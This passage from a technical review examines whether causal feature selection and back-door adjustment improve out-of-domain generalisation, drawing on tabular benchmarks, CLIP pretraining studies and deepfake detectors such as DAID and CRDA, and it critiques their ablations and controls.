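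A more direct test is to control the pretraining data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) sorted a web collection into natural photographs and renditions, such as drawings, and trained CLIP on subsets. When trained on only one of the two types, CLIP generalised only about as well as models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training on a greater variety of domains helps a lot, but that the resulting model still does worse than one trained on examples similar to the test images.

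According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), the standard benchmarks are no longer challenging enough for large models, possibly because the pretraining data include the benchmarks' test domains. A method that beats ERM on such a benchmark may have preserved what the model learned in pretraining rather than removed a confounder. A fair test of whether it removed a confounder needs an environment that is absent from both the pretraining and the training data, such as a new type of scanner.

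### Using only the causes as inputs

Tabular data avoid the pretraining problem. Their columns also have known meanings, so researchers can select causes by hand instead of relying on a network to find them. Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

They classified each task's features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The arguably causal features included all of these, plus features that plausibly affect the outcome or that both affect it and are affected by it. Some tasks also had anti-causal features, which the outcome affects.

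In the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups, the causal features included education, sex and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people eat and insulin can make them gain weight. High blood pressure was anti-causal. Of the 25 features, 4 were causal, 17 were at least arguably causal and 6 were anti-causal. In two intensive-care tasks, only 5 of 7,491 features counted as causal.

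For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks, with 50 tuning trials per method. They chose models by validation accuracy in the training domains. The main results are:

- In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy both in familiar and in new domains, up to error bars.
- In all 16, the arguably causal features did at least as well as the smaller causal set, again up to error bars.
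- In 7 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome.
- The drop in accuracy from familiar to new domains was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in 7 tasks. The causal features had a smaller drop in one task, hospital mortality, but only because they predicted the majority outcome.
- Adding anti-causal features to causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all 5 tasks that had them.

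IRM and four other causal methods could run on 8 tasks, and none of the five beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search data for causes usually found none. One classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

Because some features might be in the wrong group, Nastl and Hardt also removed or added single features and tried 500 random subsets per task. The conclusion held except in a task about students' answers to exercises, where removing the skill being tested improved accuracy in new domains. This exception doesn't support the case for causal features, since the skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly.

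These results are consistent with causal theory. A model that uses all the direct causes has the lowest worst-case error when the other features can change without limit. But real tabular datasets omit some causes, and the changes between, say, two American states may be mild. A symptom or other effect of the outcome can then help predict it in both states.

Nastl and Hardt suggest another explanation, which is that the best classifier for one domain is the best for all if each domain is a reweighted version of the others. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail if they also depend on the label. For example, the airline and restaurant sites contain the same four combinations of food and rating in different proportions, and a review that mentions food is probably negative on one site and probably positive on the other.

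A Markov boundary is the smallest set of variables that makes all others useless for predicting the outcome, and it includes effects as well as causes. In a 2026 study of simulated data, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, giving a model the true boundary often improved its predictions substantially, but boundaries that algorithms had recovered from data rarely beat the full set of features.

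### The reply: stability matters, not the label "causal"

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the income, public health coverage and voting tasks, which had the largest gaps in accuracy between models using only causal features and models using all features. They used Nastl and Hardt's plots of concept shift, which is a change between domains in how a feature relates to the outcome.

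Many of the features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, shifted the most, while many non-causal features hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the "causal" features were either misclassified or confounded by unrecorded variables, and that the models with all features did better because they could use stable non-causal features.

They also ran a simulation in which

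y = a x + s (b · r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of features labeled non-causal, and s is 1 in training. A regression on all features did better than a regression on x alone when s stayed at 1 in the test, but worse when s changed to −1.

A short calculation shows how large the shift has to be. Suppose x and r are independent with mean zero, the noise has variance 1, and b · r has variance V. With plenty of training data, the mean squared errors in the test are

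all features: 1 + (1 − s)² V

x alone: 1 + s² V

The regression on x alone is better only if s is below ½. Including r therefore still helps when its relation to y has lost almost half its strength. This fits the weak results for causal features on real tabular data, where shifts may weaken such relations by less than half.

The simulation generates y from r, so r is itself a cause of y, with an effect that changes between domains. The simulation therefore compares a stable feature with unstable ones, which is not quite what its labels suggest, and it would give the same result whatever the features' causal roles.

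The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt also write that the assumptions of causal theory probably fail in their data. Machlanski and colleagues agree that non-causal features can be stable and that leaving them out discards information, but they criticise choosing features without first checking whether they are stable. That check is unreliable when there are few environments, as the example of greenness and brightness showed. Neither paper tests back-door adjustment, which keeps a confounded feature and corrects for the environment.

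### Hidden confounders and predictions for each environment

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025; later presented at ICLR 2026) attributes the success of ERM to unrecorded confounders. In its example, y rises with x within every environment, but a hidden variable affects both, so a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. Adding summary statistics of x for each environment, such as its mean, to the regression makes the slope positive again.

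Reddy and colleagues compare this to back-door adjustment because the statistics stand in for the confounder. The regression estimates something like P(y | x, e) and makes a separate prediction for each environment, whereas back-door adjustment would average over environments. For reviews that mention food, the regression would predict 0.30 or 0.80, depending on the environment, rather than the average of 0.55. To make predictions in a new environment, a developer needs a batch of unlabelled inputs from it, which domain generalisation normally rules out.

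They also examine what changes in the data when a model improves. For each method, they changed the inputs from causal features to arguably causal features to all features, and recorded conditional informativeness and concept shift. Conditional informativeness, I(φ; y | e), is the information the learned feature φ gives about the label y within environments. Concept shift, I(y; e | φ), is the information the environment e adds about the label once φ is known. The sign consistency metric is the share of cases in which a quantity moved in the helpful direction when accuracy rose.

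| Method | Sign consistency of conditional informativeness | New domains, causal features | New domains, arguably causal | New domains, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.89 | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.75 | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's loss) | 0.69 | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 0.78 | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
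| VREx (penalises unequal losses) | 0.64 | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For concept shift, the metric was between 0.89 and 0.94 for every method, so accuracy usually rose when the added features made the environment less informative about the label. This supports collecting better measurements of whatever differs between environments. Three of the five methods in the table did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all features, which qualifies Nastl and Hardt's result. The accuracies are averages over five random settings without tuning, which may especially disadvantage IRM and VREx.

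The metric has weaker theoretical than empirical support. Reddy and colleagues state that when a hidden variable confounds x and y, and one of these causes the other, the information a prediction gives about the label equals the conditional informativeness minus whatever information the prediction fails to use. The review example is a counterexample if the site is the confounder. The mention of food gives 0.28 bits of information about the rating in the pooled data but 0.02 bits within sites, and a prediction of 0.75 or 0.15 uses all the information the mention provides. The 0.26-bit difference comes from what the mention of food reveals about the site, which is the part that back-door adjustment removes.

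The related ICLR paper *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Reddy, Verma and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, handles such shifts better than many specialised methods. It attributes this to boosting implicitly finding suitable environments.

### Deepfake detection

The same problem arises in security, in the detection of manipulated faces. Each forgery technique leaves its own artefacts, and attackers can switch to a technique that the detector was not trained on. Researchers usually train detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated videos, and test them on other collections. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), in per cent.

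*Fair Deepfake Detectors Can Generalize* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the back-door formula to estimate how a detector's fairness affects its AUC on new datasets. Here x is the detector's fairness, high or low, rather than an image. The paper adjusts for the demographic mix of the data and the capacity of the model, which might affect both fairness and AUC.

1. They divide the faces into six groups by gender and race, and use two networks, one with higher capacity than the other.
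2. They train with ordinary loss for "low fairness" and with extra weight on under-represented groups for "high fairness".
3. They compare the two within each combination of group and network, and average the differences by how common each combination is.

The average gain was 2.35 points, with a 95% interval from 1.86 to 2.80. The researchers set the training regime and applied both regimes to the same networks and groups. The regime was therefore independent of network and group, so there was no back-door path to block and the adjustment reduces to an ordinary average. The result is decent evidence that reweighting helped these detectors, but it doesn't show that fairness was the reason, because reweighting also changes other things about a model.

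The full method, DAID, weights each face by the inverse frequency of its gender and race, rescales features within each group, and pulls together the features of faces that share a label but come from different groups. These weights differ from those of back-door adjustment. If 80% of the videos of men and 50% of the videos of women are fake, both percentages stay the same after weighting, so gender still predicts the label. The weighting only makes the groups' shares, P(e), more equal.

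On each of the three new collections, DAID nevertheless improved all four detectors that Cheng and colleagues tried, by 0.9 to 4.3 points. It added at most 0.8 points on FaceForensics++ itself, where scores were already above 97. The table shows what each part of DAID contributed to the strongest detector.

| Version | DFDC | DFD | Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 63.77 | 88.59 | 81.75 |
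| With reweighting | 64.94 | 89.63 | 83.07 |
| With reweighting and rescaling | 65.96 | 90.67 | 83.98 |
| With feature alignment only | 65.40 | 89.38 | 83.59 |
| Full method | 66.85 | 91.15 | 84.39 |

In *Improving Deepfake Detection with Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Data Augmentation*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) create their environments and don't use the back-door formula. A small policy network chooses among seven ways of making fake faces. It earns rewards when the fakes deceive the detector and when the detector becomes more stable or improves on validation data. A curriculum gradually adds more and harder fakes.

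The method, CRDA, then groups training examples by how uncertain the policy network was about which forgery to choose, and uses these groups as the environments for an IRM penalty. This has a better rationale than clustering finished images. If the groups contain different kinds of forgery, blur may be strong evidence of a fake in one group and weak evidence in another, and the penalty can discourage relying on blur.

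CRDA averaged 85.0 on five new datasets, compared with 83.1 for the best competitor and 78.2 for the same network with ordinary training. On FaceForensics++ it scored 93.7, about two points less than ordinary training, so in this case the method improved results on new data but worsened them on familiar data. With ResNet-50, an older network, it did slightly worse than two simpler augmentation methods.

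| Version | Celeb-DF (version 2) | DFDC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.87 | 69.55 |
| Curriculum only | 76.34 | 70.22 |
| Curriculum and causal module | 80.95 | 73.16 |
| Curriculum and learned augmentation | 81.37 | 72.81 |
| All three | 85.36 | 74.29 |

The causal module added 4.0 and 1.5 points to a system that already had the learned augmentation, more than most causal terms add. However, the module also includes stored examples from earlier batches, extra classifier heads and a second classification loss. Zhou and colleagues removed these together with the IRM penalty, so the penalty may account for only part of the gain.

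The two papers' scores aren't comparable with each other. Xception, a standard detector that both groups trained on FaceForensics++, scores 60.6 on DFDC in Cheng and colleagues' table and 70.8 in Zhou and colleagues'. This 10-point difference for the same baseline is larger than any gain from DAID.

### Separating the causal term from what comes with it

Removing a module shows whether the module helps, but not why. A causal module usually adds parameters, training examples or another loss, and any of these can improve accuracy without correcting for a confounder. More specific controls change one property and keep the rest:

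| Control | If the gain remains, it comes from | Study that ran a version |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the environment labels | Capacity or regularisation | Landeiro and Culotta, with up to 20% of labels wrong |
| Keep the extra examples but use the ordinary loss | Augmentation | The style-transfer paper |
| Replace the causal weights with others | Averaging in general | Wu and colleagues, for CaNet |
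| Apply the same loss to plain features | The loss, not the causal estimate | Wang, Liu and colleagues, for Contrastive-ACE |
| Keep the environments but set the penalty to zero | The additional training on them | – |

Shuffling the labels is the most informative control for back-door adjustment, because it leaves the network, the loss and the amount of computation unchanged. Landeiro and Culotta's test with corrupted gender labels comes closest to this control, and its results support the causal account. The module comparisons for DAID and CRDA don't include it. It would mean randomly assigning faces to the six groups in DAID and examples to the uncertainty bands in CRDA.

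Controls also need enough repetitions. In DomainBed, the standard error for domain-adversarial training on PACS was 1.1 points over three complete runs, so a single comparison can't establish a gain of one point. Neither Cheng and colleagues' tables of DAID results nor Zhou and colleagues' tables give the variation between training runs.

Another approach is to test whether a method's advantage depends on the direction of the shift, as it did in Ding and colleagues' clinical notes. We would expect this if the method corrects for a confounder, but not if it only adds capacity or regularisation. Wang and colleagues' review data were balanced, so they couldn't show such a pattern, and Hossain and colleagues didn't vary the link between environment and label when they applied CRaFT-XDet to new scanners. A benchmark that holds out one environment at a time gives only one shift per environment,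 of unknown direction and strength, so even a fair comparison on it can't distinguish a causal correction from a generally better network.
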